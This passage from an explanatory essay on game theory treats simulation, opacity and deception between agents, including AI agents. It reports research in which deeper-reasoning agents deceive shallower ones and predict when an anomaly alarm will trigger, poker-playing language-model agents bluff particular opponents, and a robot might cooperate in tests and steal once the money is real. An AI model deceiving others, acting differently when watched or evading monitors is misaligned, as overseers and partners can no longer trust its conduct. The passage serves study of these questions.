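| 85% | 0 | 32 |
| 83.3% | −2 | 33.3 |
| Below 83.3% | −2, because she walks out | 0 |

If the robot cooperates with 85 percent probability, Alice only just recovers the cost of the simulation. Bob can set the probability lower, because by the time Alice sees it she has already spent the 2 and can't get it back. She will trust any robot that leaves her no worse off than walking out. Trusting a robot that cooperates with probability p is worth 20p − 100(1 − p), which is zero when p is 100/120, or about 83.3 percent.

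Whatever Alice does, Bob does at least as well with this robot as with one that always cooperates. But Alice gains nothing by trusting it, so she has no reason to spend anything on simulating it. If she doesn't simulate, Bob will send a thief, so she walks out, just as she would if simulation were impossible.

### How partial trust stops the slide

The result changes if Alice can trust the robot partly, perhaps by putting the money in a safer bank that charges more. In the 2024 paper's example, Alice and Bob each gain 10 with partial trust if the robot cooperates. If it steals, Alice loses 25 and Bob gains 25. The robot can't tell whether she has trusted it fully or partly.

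Full trust is still worth 120p − 100 to Alice, and partial trust is worth 35p − 25. These are equal at p = 75/85, or 88.2 percent. (The paper gives the two thresholds as 83.5 and 88.3 percent, slightly above the exact values implied by the game's payoffs.) If Bob's robot cooperates less often than that, Alice switches to partial trust and his average falls from 29.4 to about 11.8. He therefore lowers the robot's cooperation rate only to 88.2 percent, where trusting it is worth 5.9 to Alice, more than the 2 that simulating it takes off her payoff.

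With these payoffs, Bob still sends an outright thief 8 percent of the time, hoping that Alice won't check, and otherwise sends the 88.2 percent robot. Alice simulates 31 percent of the time and otherwise trusts partly without checking. On average, she earns about 3.4 and Bob earns about 17.2, which is worse for both than if she could see the robot's action, but better than walking out.

Kovařík and colleagues prove that policy simulation helps in a broad class of games like this one, provided that Bob gains enough from full trust and that some form of partial trust offers Alice more potential gain per dollar at risk than full trust does. Here, Alice risks 100 to gain 20 under full trust and 25 to gain 10 under partial trust. Lending half the money on the original terms would not help, because she would risk 50 to gain 10, the same ratio as full trust.

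Policy simulation stops helping if the robot can see how far Alice trusts it before it acts. Bob could then program it to steal whenever she trusts it only partly. Alice would be left to choose between trusting it fully and walking out, and the cooperation rate would fall back to 83.3 percent. Kovařík and colleagues prove that policy simulation can't create an equilibrium that is better for both players in any finite game where the robot sees the simulator's move before acting, as long as the robot never picks a response when another would be better for both.

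They also show that policy simulation can help when the players have to coordinate as well as trust each other. Suppose Alice and Bob each have a favourite joint project, and they have to choose the same one before trust becomes an issue. Bob mostly goes along with Alice's favourite but sometimes insists on his own, so she has a reason to pay to find out which project his robot will choose. For games in general, deciding whether policy simulation would help is NP-hard, so no known method is quick for every large game.

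### Why some privacy can help both sides

Sometimes people can cooperate only if one of them can keep a secret. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues' 2023 paper, Alice invites Bob to start a business that will earn each of them 100. Bob then protects the money with a four-letter password, which has 456,976 possibilities. A wrong guess would send Alice to jail, so she doesn't try to guess it. If she could simulate Bob's choice of password, she would steal the money. Bob would expect this and turn down her offer, so both would be better off if simulation were too expensive to use.

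If Alice could learn only Bob's policy, she would find out that he picks letters at random but not which letters he picked, so the money would be safe. In 2024, Kovařík and colleagues added a password of this kind to the partial-trust game. They proved that in some games, policy simulation creates a better equilibrium for both players but action simulation does not. In their game, action simulation leaves both players worse off than no simulation would, because Bob refuses to take part.

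Bob can make his robot cheaper or more expensive to simulate. In the first trust game with action simulation, Alice earns 17.6 when the cost is 2 and 8 when it is 10, but Bob earns 20 either way. He therefore gains by bringing the cost below 16.7, but has no reason of his own to lower it further. If he pays Alice to analyze the robot, she may do it carelessly and keep some of the money. In some games, both players do best when simulation is neither free nor too expensive to use, because Bob would exploit Alice if she never simulated, and she would exploit him if she always did.

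An agent can also be worse off when others know it can simulate them. In one game in the 2023 paper, the ordinary equilibrium gives Alice 2 and Bob 1. If Bob knows that Alice will simulate his robot, he can send one that always takes his other action. Her best response then gives her only 1 and him 2.

These results assume that Alice examines the same robot she will later deal with. Bob might give her false code, or change it after she has read it. The results also assume that the robot can't tell a simulation from the real transaction. If it could, it might cooperate in every test and steal once the money was real.

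### Refusing to deal with an agent that randomizes

Alice could stop the robot's chance of being honest from falling towards 83.3 percent if she could commit to walking away from any robot that might steal. Bob would then have to send either a completely honest robot or one she would reject if she checked it. The equilibrium would be the same as when she could see the action, with Bob sending a thief 2 percent of the time. But once she had checked a robot with a 99 percent chance of being honest, keeping her commitment would mean giving up an expected gain of 18.8. Both papers on simulation rule out such a commitment because they assume that she always chooses her best response.

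The philosopher Robert Nozick used a rule like this in 1969, when he presented Newcomb's problem. A being that predicts people's choices very reliably offers someone two boxes. The first contains $1,000. The second contains $1 million if the being predicted that the person would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted that the person would take both. The being also leaves the second box empty if it predicts that the person will consciously randomize, for instance by tossing a coin.

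Without this rule, a person might exploit a predictor that knew only the odds. Suppose the predictor fills the second box whenever someone is more likely than not to take it alone. A person who takes it alone 51 percent of the time will always find the million there and will get the extra $1,000 the other 49 percent of the time, for an average of $1,000,490. Under Nozick's rule, the same person averages $490. The rule gives people a strong reason to choose predictably, but it works because the being's behaviour is fixed. Kovařík and colleagues point out that predictors in this literature generally don't act strategically, whereas Alice does.

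### Being readable enough to be trusted

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) considers how easily people can read one another. It compares straightforward maximizers, who cheat whenever they would benefit, with constrained maximizers, who cooperate with people they expect to cooperate in return. MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* presents the argument as two claims, first that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer because others will then cooperate, and second that it is then rational to act on that disposition.

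Whether the first step works depends on how well people can recognize each other's dispositions. If people are opaque, a cheat can pass as a cooperator and take advantage of everyone who trusts him. If they are transparent, cooperators can find each other and avoid cheats. Gauthier thought real people are translucent, meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing but not with certainty.

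Suppose two people get 2 each if they cooperate and 1 each if they don't, while a cheat gets 3 from a cooperator who trusts him and leaves the cooperator with 0. Suppose also that half the population are cooperators, and that two cooperators who meet recognize each other 90 percent of the time. If a cheat fools a cooperator with probability q, cooperators average 1.45 − 0.5q and cheats average 1 + q, so cooperators do better as long as q is below 30 percent. If only one person in ten is a cooperator, q has to be below about 8 percent, because cooperators meet cheats more often and have fewer chances to gain from each other.

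Sobel (2020), in *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, describes how Gauthier weighed arguments for and against straightforward maximizing among transparent people. The argument for it is that cheating leaves a person better off whatever others do. Gauthier rejected this because what others do depends on the disposition they see. If two transparent people are each willing to cooperate only with someone who is going to cooperate, each may also wait for the other to decide first.

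Parfit (2001) pointed out that people would do best to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to break promises whenever they would benefit. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to keep this up, because they would sometimes fail to conceal their intentions. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well people can detect deception. Conduct is weak evidence of a person's motives if people with bad motives gain by behaving well in public.

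*Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception* gives some support to Parfit's worry. Its theoretical model implies that when animals cooperate only with partners who seem to cooperate, those that fake cooperation gain an advantage because they get the benefits without helping in return. The paper also reports a comparison between species that fits the model, but most of its data on deception come from anecdotes, which may reflect what observers expected to see.

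An owner of an AI agent has less trouble with the second step of Gauthier's argument, because a robot with fixed code follows that code, while a person who has received a benefit must still decide whether to keep his promise. The owner can also choose how readable to make the robot. But the 83.3 percent robot shows that someone may read an agent's policy accurately and still not gain by trusting it.

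### How a secret rule can hurt its owner

A bank that keeps its credit-scoring formula secret can't stop applicants from trying to work it out. In Germany, for example, campaigners collected people's credit records to reconstruct the secret formula used by SCHUFA, a credit-scoring company. According to *Bayesian Strategic Classification* (2024), Ghalme and colleagues were the first to prove that secrecy can increase error. This increase is called the price of opacity.

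Suppose applicants with a true score of 600 or more will repay, and anyone can raise their score by up to 100 points through tricks such as opening extra credit cards. If the bank publishes a pass mark of 700, everyone with a true score of at least 600 will reach it and everyone else will give up, so the bank will make no mistakes.

Now suppose the bank keeps the pass mark secret and applicants think it is 690. Those with true scores from 600 to 689 raise them to exactly 690 and fail. Those from 690 to 699 think they have already passed, so they do nothing and also fail. A guess 10 points too low leads the bank to reject every good applicant with a score between 600 and 699. If applicants had guessed 710 instead, the bank would have lost only those with scores from 600 to 609, who would have thought the mark was out of reach.

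Small errors matter so much because everyone who games the rule tends to stop right where they think the pass mark is. Ghalme and colleagues prove that, in their model, secrecy changes results only by failing applicants who would have passed under a published rule. Some of these applicants deserve to fail, so secrecy can correct mistakes, but no more than the published rule makes. If the published rule is wrong about 5 percent of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 20 percent, secrecy corrects the result for at most 5 percent of applicants and makes it wrong for at least 15 percent. The price of opacity, meaning the increase in the error rate, is therefore at least 10 percentage points. In general, secrecy increases the error rate whenever it changes the result for more than twice the share of applicants that the published rule gets wrong.

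Ghalme and colleagues tested this with 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, an American lending platform, using Prosper's risk ratings as the correct answers. They simulated applicants who studied past decisions and then adjusted their details. When each applicant had only a few examples to learn from, secrecy raised the bank's error rate by about 9 percentage points. With 4,096 examples, it still raised the rate by about 4 points. Since the applicants were simulated, the experiment doesn't measure how hard real borrowers would try to game the rule.

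When the simulated applicants had very few examples, secrecy led the bank to reject roughly half of the creditworthy people it would have approved under a published rule. Well-connected applicants have more examples to learn from, so secrecy harms them less. *Bayesian Strategic Classification* describes related work by Bechavod and others, who found that unequal access to examples can make the results unfair to whole groups.

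In other experiments, Ghalme and colleagues found cases where secrecy reduced the bank's errors. Their main results also assume that the bank sets its rule as if applicants knew it exactly. A bank that could predict applicants' guesses could instead design the rule around them. Secrecy is risky because the bank may not know what applicants believe about the rule, and so may not be able to predict how they will behave.

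### Paying by the toss of a coin

Other organizations have tried to prevent gaming by leaving people unsure what will count. Jeremy Bentham argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know which part the examiners would test. When a magazine ranked American law schools by public rules, some schools cut their full-time enrolment to raise the median test scores that counted, and others created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figures.

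*Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) analyses an employer who wants a worker to put effort into two tasks. The worker knows which task he finds easier, but the employer doesn't. If she pays the same known rate for both, he does only the easier one. She can't correct this by paying more for the harder task, because she doesn't know which it is. She could offer a choice of two contracts, one for each type of worker, but each type will be tempted by the contract meant for the other type. Ederer and colleagues prove that no menu of contracts with known, fixed rates can get both types to work on both tasks.

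Their solution is for the employer to announce that she will decide at random, after the work is done, which task earns the higher rate. Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between mathematics and reading. An hour of mathematics raises her pupils' scores by 1.5 points, and an hour of reading by 1. At a known rate of $10 a point, she teaches only mathematics and earns $150. If the school will instead toss a coin and pay $20 a point for one subject and nothing for the other, teaching only mathematics gives her an even chance of earning nothing.

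If she values money according to its square root, so that each extra dollar matters less than the last, she does best by spending six hours on mathematics and four on reading. She then earns either $180 or $80, an average of $130. A teacher who finds reading easier would make the opposite split, so the school doesn't need to know which type it has hired.

But the teacher now faces a risk, and would accept a guaranteed $125 instead of the gamble, $25 less than she had under the known rate. She loses $20 because she spends time on her weaker subject and $5 because of the uncertainty, so the school may have to pay more to keep her. If she didn't mind risk, she would go back to teaching only mathematics and the coin toss would achieve nothing.

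Ederer and colleagues find that known rates are better when workers don't mind risk much, when the employer knows which task each worker prefers, or when she cares little about balance between the tasks. Random rates are better when workers only slightly prefer one task to the other, or when they dislike risk strongly and the employer can measure their performance accurately. In these cases, the employer can do almost as well as if she knew each worker's preference. The comparison covers only contracts that pay a set rate for each unit of measured performance, and a more complicated known contract might do better still.

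Unlike the bank, this employer tells people her policy and hides only the result of the draw. Because the worker knows the odds, the employer can predict how he will respond. If the formula were secret, he would have to guess the odds, and she would have to guess what he believed them to be before she could predict his response.

### Hiding a motive from oneself

A person's face and voice may reveal a motive he wants to hide. In 1976, the evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers suggested that if people are good at spotting liars, natural selection may favour some self-deception, because a person who doesn't know his real motive won't show signs of concealing it. A politician who wants power for its own sake may seem more sincere if he believes he wants it for the public good.

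This kind of concealment works best against someone who reads a person's expression or asks about their intentions. It would protect much less against someone who could run a copy of that person. If the hidden motive still affects what the politician does, the copy would make the same self-serving decisions, whatever it believed about its reasons.

*Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others* reports a test outside the laboratory. Observers overrated people who overestimated their own ability at a task and underrated people who underestimated it. This fits Trivers's theory, but the study deals with beliefs about ability, not hidden motives. Observers may simply have taken confidence as a sign of skill, and some of the overconfident people may have made an honest mistake.

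Self-deception might help people deceive others because lying takes mental effort, and signs of that effort can give a liar away. In an experiment reported in *Self-Deception Reduces Cognitive Load*, participants who deceived themselves said they had used less mental effort than those who knowingly deceived others. These self-reports may be unreliable when the subject is self-deception, and the result doesn't establish that observers would have found the self-deceivers harder to catch.

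The evidence against Trivers's theory comes from an experiment in *Good Liars Are Neither ‘Dark’ Nor Self-Deceptive*, in which people told others both truths and lies. Participants who were more prone to self-deception were less credible overall. But they presumably knew when they were lying in the experiment, even if they often deceived themselves about other things. A closer test would compare people who have come to believe a particular falsehood with people who tell it knowingly.

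Even if self-deception makes people more convincing, it can harm them, because they may act on the false belief. A general who persuades himself that his army is stronger than it is may frighten an enemy into backing down, but he may also start a war he would have avoided if he had only been bluffing.

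## Whether modelers or the agents they model gain the upper hand

An agent that hides from its rivals gives them a reason to study it more closely, which gives it a reason to hide more. If more effort always helped, both sides would escalate indefinitely. This escalation would not occur if an agent could defy every possible prediction, and one philosopher argued in the 1960s that such an agent could exist.

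### An agent determined to defy predictions

In *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, Scriven (1965) imagines a person who cares more about proving a predictor wrong than about which option he takes. He has to turn left or right, and he knows everything the predictor knows about him, as well as the scientific laws she relies on. Before he chooses, he repeats her calculation, then turns the opposite way from the one it predicts.

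The predictor gains nothing by keeping her prediction secret, because the avoider works it out for himself. If she reverses it because she expects him to do the opposite, he will repeat that step too. Whatever she finally predicts will be false. But true information can't imply a false conclusion, so Scriven concludes that her information, if it is all true, implies no prediction and she can only guess. A third person watching them both might predict what the avoider will do, but only if the avoider isn't trying to defy that person too or doesn't know what that person knows.

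If there is a prediction to copy, copying it and doing something else works better than choosing at random. When the avoider chooses at random among n options, the predictor is still right one time in n. With two options, copying the prediction raises his chance of escape from 50 to 100 percent, but with ten options it raises it only from 90 to 100. Scriven notes that copying is also risky. If the avoider is wrong about what the predictor knows, he may do exactly what she expects, so he may prefer to randomize.

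The avoider can also give himself more options. In Scriven's Cold War example, the United States has a 75 percent chance of stopping an attack on a city if it concentrates its defences there. If the Soviet Union chooses its target at random from two cities, the defence succeeds 37.5 percent of the time. With five cities, the defence succeeds only 15 percent of the time. Scriven advises the predictor to save any secret information she obtains about the avoider until the stakes are high, because acting on it will show him that she has it.

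### Whether both sides can finish calculating

Lewis and Richardson replied in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966) that Scriven's argument assumes the predictor and the avoider both have time to finish their calculations. The predictor must work out what the avoider will do, including any calculation the avoider makes, while the avoider must repeat the predictor's calculation. How much computing each needs therefore depends on how much the other does.

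Suppose the predictor and the avoider each need at least one more step of calculation than the other can perform. If the avoider can perform 1,000 steps and the predictor 1,001, the predictor finishes and the avoider runs out of time before he learns her prediction, so she is right. If he can perform 1,002 steps instead, he finishes and she has to guess. They cannot both finish, whatever the numbers. Scriven's proof needs a case in which both do, and Lewis and Richardson saw no reason to think such a case exists.

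"Scriven on Human Unpredictability," by David Lewis and Jane Richardson, argues that ordinary language hides the problem with claiming that an avoider, someone trying to escape prediction, could escape every predictor. For any avoider, there could be a predictor with enough computing power to predict him, and for any predictor, there could be an avoider with enough to escape her. Neither claim implies that one avoider could escape every predictor. Giving the avoider unlimited time wouldn't settle the matter, because a predictor could have unlimited time too, and they might both calculate forever.

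The reply defeats Scriven's proof, but each side can still overtake the other by adding computing power. Lewis and Richardson compare this race to Lewis F. Richardson's analysis of rival states' armaments, where stability is possible only if some pair of armament levels satisfies both states at once.

An avoider who would lose this contest can still randomize, which makes him as unpredictable as his random device. Randomizing is probably safer for an AI agent that must act within a second, because a modeler with a week to study a copy of it will usually finish her calculation.

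### Depth of mentalizing

Agents tend to reason about one another through a few levels of "she thinks that I think", and rarely simulate one another completely. The number of levels is an agent's depth of mentalizing. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) numbers the levels from −1, where an agent reacts to events without modeling anyone. A level-0 agent models others as level −1, a level-1 agent models them as level 0, and so on.

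Suppose a level −1 player of rock-paper-scissors favours rock. A level-0 opponent notices this and plays paper. A level-1 player expects paper and plays scissors, a level-2 player expects scissors and plays rock, and a level-3 player expects rock and plays paper. Each beats the player one level below. But the level-3 player's paper loses to the level-1 player's scissors, so reasoning further helps only if a player knows how far the opponent has reasoned. *How much does it help to know* describes simulated agents that handle this by keeping several hypotheses about what the opponent will do. Each extra level adds one prediction, and the agent compares them all with the opponent's actions.

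In models where each agent reasons to a fixed depth, an agent can't correctly represent an opponent that reasons more deeply than it does. The opponent's reasoning includes a model of the agent, so to represent the opponent, the agent would have to contain a complete model of itself. People and language models may not reason to a fixed depth, so this limit may apply less strictly to them.

Alon and colleagues show how a deeper agent can exploit a shallower one in a twelve-round ultimatum game. In each round, a sender offers the receiver a share of a sum of money. If the receiver accepts, they split the money that way, and if it refuses, neither gets anything. The receiver is at level 0 and knows of three simple types of sender. One makes random offers. The other two start with low offers and raise them after a refusal, but one always wants to keep at least 10 percent and the other at least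 50 percent. The receiver can therefore get more from these two by refusing their early offers. Refusing a random sender achieves nothing, so the receiver should accept whatever that sender offers.

A level-1 sender foresees this and pretends to be random. It opens with a fairly generous offer, which a simple self-interested sender would almost never make. It then cuts its offers sharply, and the receiver keeps accepting them. The receiver sees nothing wrong because a random sender is as likely to make that series of low offers as any other. On average, the deceptive sender kept 40 to 70 percent more than the receiver expected, depending on the sender's minimum.

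### An alarm for opponents that don't fit the model

The receiver could have noticed the deception without understanding it. A sender that chose at random among the eleven possible offers, from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten, would offer 10 percent or less five times in a row only about once in 5,000 attempts. The receiver had asked which of the types it knew fitted best, but not whether any of them fitted well. Alon and colleagues' remedy adds this second question:

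1. The receiver simulates many games against each type of sender it knows, recording the offers and its own winnings.
2. It compares the real offers with the simulated ones. One method is to compress each series of offers with gzip, a common file-compression program, because a series with many repeated offers shrinks more than a typical random one.
3. It checks whether its total winnings so far fall within the normal range for each type.
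4. It rules out any type that fails either test, for the rest of the game.
5. If no type is left, it concludes that the sender is outside its model and switches to a policy that makes exploitation costly.

In the ultimatum game, the receiver's new policy is to refuse every remaining offer, which leaves both sides with nothing. The sender can foresee these refusals by simulating the receiver, so it has a reason not to trigger them. The defence depends on the sender's skill as a modeler, because a sender that couldn't predict the refusals might trigger them by accident, and both sides would lose.

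With the alarm in place, the deeper sender still pretended to be random, but it had to vary its offers and give away more money. At one setting, the ratio of the sender's winnings to the receiver's fell by more than 40 percent. Other settings backfired, and some cut the receiver's own winnings by more than half. A strict alarm also flagged truly random senders as deceivers. The sender that wanted to keep half the money would play only when the alarm was lenient.

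No setting worked best against every sender, and Alon and colleagues acknowledge that a deeper agent can predict exactly when the alarm will go off. Such an agent can take as much as the alarm allows, then set it off once the remaining rounds are no longer worth playing. The alarm limits exploitation, but senders also learn from it how to disguise themselves better.

### What the alarm does in pure competition

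Alon and colleagues' other test uses two zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The computer picks one of the games at random, and the players play it for twelve rounds. The row player, which may know which game was picked, chooses top or bottom. The column player, which never knows, chooses left, middle or right. The table shows how much the row player gains from the column player in each round.

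| Game and row player's choice | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1, top | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Game 1, bottom | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Game 2, top | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Game 2, bottom | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The players learn their winnings only at the end, so the column player has to infer the game from the row player's choices. A simple row player that knows the game picks top in Game 1 and bottom in Game 2, the choices with the highest average payoff against an opponent choosing at random. A level-0 column player works out which game it is and picks the column where it loses nothing.

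A level-1 row player exploits this by bluffing on its first move. The column player draws the wrong conclusion and picks the column that loses it 4 points, and the average gap between the two players' rewards is 7 points. A level-2 column player recognizes the bluff and picks the right column, earning 2 points each time the row player bluffs.

If the level-1 row player has the alarm, it notices that these choices don't fit a level-0 opponent. It then switches to the row with the better worst case, which is top in Game 1 and bottom in Game 2. The column player responds with the column where it loses nothing, and both get zero. The exploitation ends, but the row player has revealed which game they are playing.

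The row player could do better by randomizing. Suppose that in Game 1 it has a 75 percent chance of playing top in every round and a 25 percent chance of playing bottom in every round, and that in Game 2 these odds are reversed. A column player that knows this policy and sees top can infer only that there is a 75 percent chance of Game 1. It would then lose an average of 0.75 × 4 = 3 a round by playing left, 0.25 × 4 = 1 by playing middle, and 0.75 × 2 − 0.25 × 2 = 1 by playing right. If it sees bottom, the average losses from left and middle are swapped.

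The row player therefore wins at least 1 per round on average, whatever the column player does. The column player gains nothing from deeper mentalizing, because it already knows the policy and can't see the draw.

### What evolution favours

Miller argues in *Protean Primates* that this contest has occurred many times in evolution. When animals become good at predicting one another, natural selection tends to favour those that are hard to predict. For instance, prey animals often dodge erratically, which defeats a predator that aims for where they are about to be. Miller calls such behaviour protean and expects the same reasoning to apply to the social tactics of primates. The rats that played against prediction programs, by contrast, became more random within their own lifetimes. If a prey animal's turns were truly random, no predator could get better at predicting them, so selection should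 favour faster or more agile predators instead.

Stefan Sarkadi's *An Arms Race in Theory-of-Mind* (2023) simulates societies in which some agents deceive and others investigate deception, with agents reasoning about one another's minds at different depths. The investigators had to reason one level deeper than the deceivers to dominate them. This led to a cycle of dominance, which Sarkadi describes as an arms race. Population size and whether agents learned from one another also affected which strategies succeeded.

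But evolution doesn't always favour deeper reasoning. The economist Erik Mohlin showed in 2012 that shallow reasoners can survive alongside deeper ones under plausible conditions. The rock-paper-scissors example suggests why. If everyone reasoned at level 3 and played paper, a level-1 newcomer playing scissors would beat them all.

*Evolution of a Theory of Mind* (2024) reports simulations of the centipede game, in which two players alternate. On each turn, a player either takes the larger share of a pot and ends the game, or passes and lets the pot grow. A perfect reasoner knows that the other player would take the larger share on the last turn, so she would take it on the turn before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier turn, so she ends the game on the first turn. In the simulations, agents with limited reasoning flourished as long as they sometimes made mistakes and could hope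 for larger gains later. They also evolved to be too optimistic.

Modeling is more valuable when the situation keeps changing. Arthur Robson and Nikolaus Robalino (2016) found that agents who learn what others want have an advantage over agents who learn only which moves have worked before, because they can apply what they know to games they haven't played. The advantage survives if the extra mental capacity is only a small burden. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) reach a related conclusion in *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*.

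In *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Heller and Mohlin model agents whose preferences and sophistication evolve together. Greater sophistication directly reduces an agent's payoff, but lets it deceive less sophisticated agents about what it wants and intends to do. Even with this deception, they found that essentially the only stable populations are efficient ones, in which the agents' combined payoff is as high as possible.

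Efficient cooperation lasts only if the sophistication needed to deceive lowers an agent's payoff by more than cheating raises it. Suppose cooperators earn 3 each, while a deceiver who cheats them earns 5. If the sophistication lowers that by 3, the deceiver is left with 2, less than the cooperators. If it lowers it by only 1, the deceiver is left with 4 and deception spreads. Cheaper computing could therefore make cooperation between AI agents less stable, unless it also made deception easier to detect.

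### Learning from what others do

An agent that can't read its opponent's code has to learn from the opponent's actions. Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved in 2001 that in some repeated games, perfectly rational players can't learn to predict each other, even approximately, whatever learning rules they use. The problem arises when each player is uncertain about the other's payoffs.

Suppose two people play matching pennies repeatedly, and each has slightly unusual payoffs that the other doesn't know. For almost any probability a player assigns to her opponent choosing heads, she has a single best response and will choose it. She randomizes only if that probability makes heads and tails exactly equally good for her, which is very unlikely.

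Each player will usually have decided before the next toss. The two players can't both predict each other well and respond rationally for long, because whichever one expects to lose will change his or her choice and make the other's prediction wrong.

Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved in 1993 that rational players learn to predict each other if their initial beliefs give some weight to the strategies the players actually use. Foster and Young showed that this condition can fail when payoffs are private. Their result covers players who see only each other's actions, so it leaves open whether reading an opponent's code would solve the problem.

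Buyers and sellers share some interests, but they may still learn to hide their preferences from each other. *Emergent Deception and Skepticism via Theory of Mind* describes simulated buyers whose actions show a seller what they want. The more sophisticated buyers acted in ways that revealed less about what they wanted, and suspicious sellers learned to interpret their actions differently. Alon and colleagues give the example of a buyer who feigns interest in an item he doesn't want so that the seller will offer the one he does want at a lower price.

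Suppose a buyer is choosing between two items, and only half the time does he look first at the one he prefers. The seller then learns no more from his first look than if she had never tried to model him, and she may lose the sale by setting the wrong price.

### Language models at the poker table

Recent evidence suggests that language models begin to deceive particular opponents once they can build up models of those opponents. Lin and Hou (2026), in *Readable Minds*, had three copies of Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet play poker against one another in 20 sessions of 100 hands each. The agents could keep written notes from one hand to the next in five sessions, received advice on poker strategy in another five, had both in five, and had neither in five.

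The agents with notes soon began to describe their opponents, first with labels such as "aggressive player" and later with predictions of what an opponent would do in particular situations. Some also wrote about what an opponent thought of them. One agent wrote that its bluffs would succeed because its opponent knew it played cautiously.

All the agents bluffed, although nobody had told them to deceive. Lin and Hou separately counted the bluffs based on a prediction that a particular opponent would fold. These occurred in 18.2 percent of hands when the agents had both notes and advice, 11.6 percent with only notes, and none without notes.

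The evidence that the agents understood their opponents is weaker. Of the 56 descriptions checked, 55.4 percent were right about how the opponent differed from the others, which is not reliably better than chance. The agents did tend to write more emphatic descriptions of opponents whose play was more unusual. Agents with notes changed how they played after describing an opponent, but one of the statistical tests found no significant difference from agents without notes.

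The experiment may also exaggerate the effect of memory. Language models judged how deeply each agent was modeling by reading its notes, but agents without memory couldn't keep notes. The two groups also had different instructions, because one could write files and the other was forbidden to. All the players were copies of one model, so they may have had few real differences to discover. The result is preliminary because each combination had only five sessions, though the contrast between some targeted bluffing and none is striking.

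Telling a model to consider another agent's beliefs may not be enough to change its behaviour. Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf (2026), in *Belief Without Behavior*, tested eleven models that process both images and text. One agent knew which of two boxes held a reward and had to guide another agent to it or away from it. Instructing the first agent to model the second produced no reliable change in behaviour, even when the first was supposed to mislead the second. These were open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest systems.

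The poker agents with notes followed a standard cautious but aggressive strategy in 67 percent of their opening decisions, compared with 79 percent for agents that had advice but no notes. Lin and Hou interpret the difference as an attempt to exploit particular opponents. Like the language models that stopped randomizing against weaker opponents, the agents with notes may have become easier to exploit themselves.

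### Where the race can stop

In a two-player game of pure competition, the race can stop once a player randomizes with the equilibrium odds and hides each draw, because the minimax guarantee then holds however closely the opponent studies that player. Players may take a long time to reach this point because the right odds can be hard to calculate in a large game, and modeling still helps against an opponent who hasn't found them. The guarantee fails with three or more players, as at Lin and Hou's poker table, because two of them can play in ways that hurt the third.

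When the players also share some interests, a player may be able to guarantee itself very little. In the ultimatum game, the receiver can guarantee itself only zero, because the sender may never offer anything. To get more, the receiver has to influence the sender's offers, so both sides continue to benefit from modeling each other.

The alarm shows how this can lead to conflict. Suppose the receiver can set it to go off if the sender gives away less than a chosen share on average. One type of sender will give up to 90 percent and the other up to 50 percent, and the receiver can't tell which it faces. Setting the alarm at 50 percent earns the receiver 50 percent from either type, while setting it at 90 percent earns 90 percent from the first type and nothing from the second, which refuses to play.

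If there is a 30 percent chance that the sender is the second type, the stricter alarm is the better choice because it yields 0.7 × 90 = 63 on average, although 30 percent of the time both sides get nothing. The same gamble leads to war in Fearon's model. As in that model, a receiver that could see the sender's type would avoid the breakdown, but a sender that could give more may gain by hiding its type.

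## Whether agents would choose opacity even at the risk of conflict

An agent that conceals how much it could afford to give up may get a better deal, or it may get no deal at all. Better modeling would remove that risk if agents let others model them, but they may prefer to hide and accept more conflict. The argument that they would has four steps:

1. Being modeled well costs an agent something.
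2. The agent can make itself harder to model at a tolerable price.
3. It does so even though conflict becomes more likely.
4. The uncertainty it creates is of the kind that makes bargaining fail.

Being modeled can hurt a weak state and help a strong one, as in the bargaining example based on Fearon's model. The burden of hiding also varies. A program can keep a random number secret with almost no effort, but a state that hides an army has to guard its bases and catch spies, and an agent that hides its decision rule may lose partners who wanted to examine it first.

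An agent can have good reason to hide even when hiding raises the risk of conflict. Suppose hiding takes 6 units of value from the other side, gives them to the agent, and uses up 1 unit of the agent's own. It also adds five percentage points to the chance of a conflict in which each side would lose 60. The added risk lowers each side's expected value by 3, so on average hiding leaves the agent 2 better off and the other side 9 worse off. Together they lose 7, but the agent has no reason to count the other side's losses when it decides whether to hide.

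### Two states that arm in secret

Fearon starts with states that already have private information. Meirowitz and Sartori (2008), in *Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War*, explain how states might create it. Two states begin with no private information, invest in military strength, and then bargain. If bargaining fails, they fight a war whose value to each depends on the strength of both. In a large class of such models, each state has reason to keep the other uncertain about its strength, even though this creates a risk of war.

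If both sides could predict how much each would arm, at least one of them would gain by secretly doing something else. *Dispute Resolution Institutions and Strategic Militarization* (Meirowitz, Morelli and colleagues, 2019) analyses a simple version in which each state either arms or doesn't, and neither sees the other's choice. Suppose two states dispute a prize worth 100, arming costs 9, and a war destroys 20 of the 100. States of equal strength each win half the time, so war is worth 40 to each. An armed state beats an unarmed one 80 percent of the time, so war is worth 64 to the armed state and 16 to the other.

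If each state expects the other to stay unarmed, they split the prize and get 50 each. But a state that secretly arms can expect 64 from fighting, or 55 after paying for its weapons, so staying unarmed is not stable.

Suppose instead that each state expects the other to arm, and they settle for an even split. Each then keeps 41 of its 50 after spending 9 on weapons. A state that secretly doesn't arm keeps all 50, because the other side thinks it is armed. If only one state is expected to arm, the other will concede 64 to it, so it too can save the 9 and bluff. Therefore, no predictable pattern of arming keeps the peace.

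The states therefore arm with some probability q. An armed state demands 64, and an unarmed opponent accepts 36 to avoid a war. Two unarmed states split the prize, and two armed states make incompatible demands and go to war. An unarmed state averages 50(1 − q) + 36q, and an armed one averages 64(1 − q) + 40q − 9. These averages are equal when q is 50 percent, at which point each state averages 43 and a quarter of disputes end in war.

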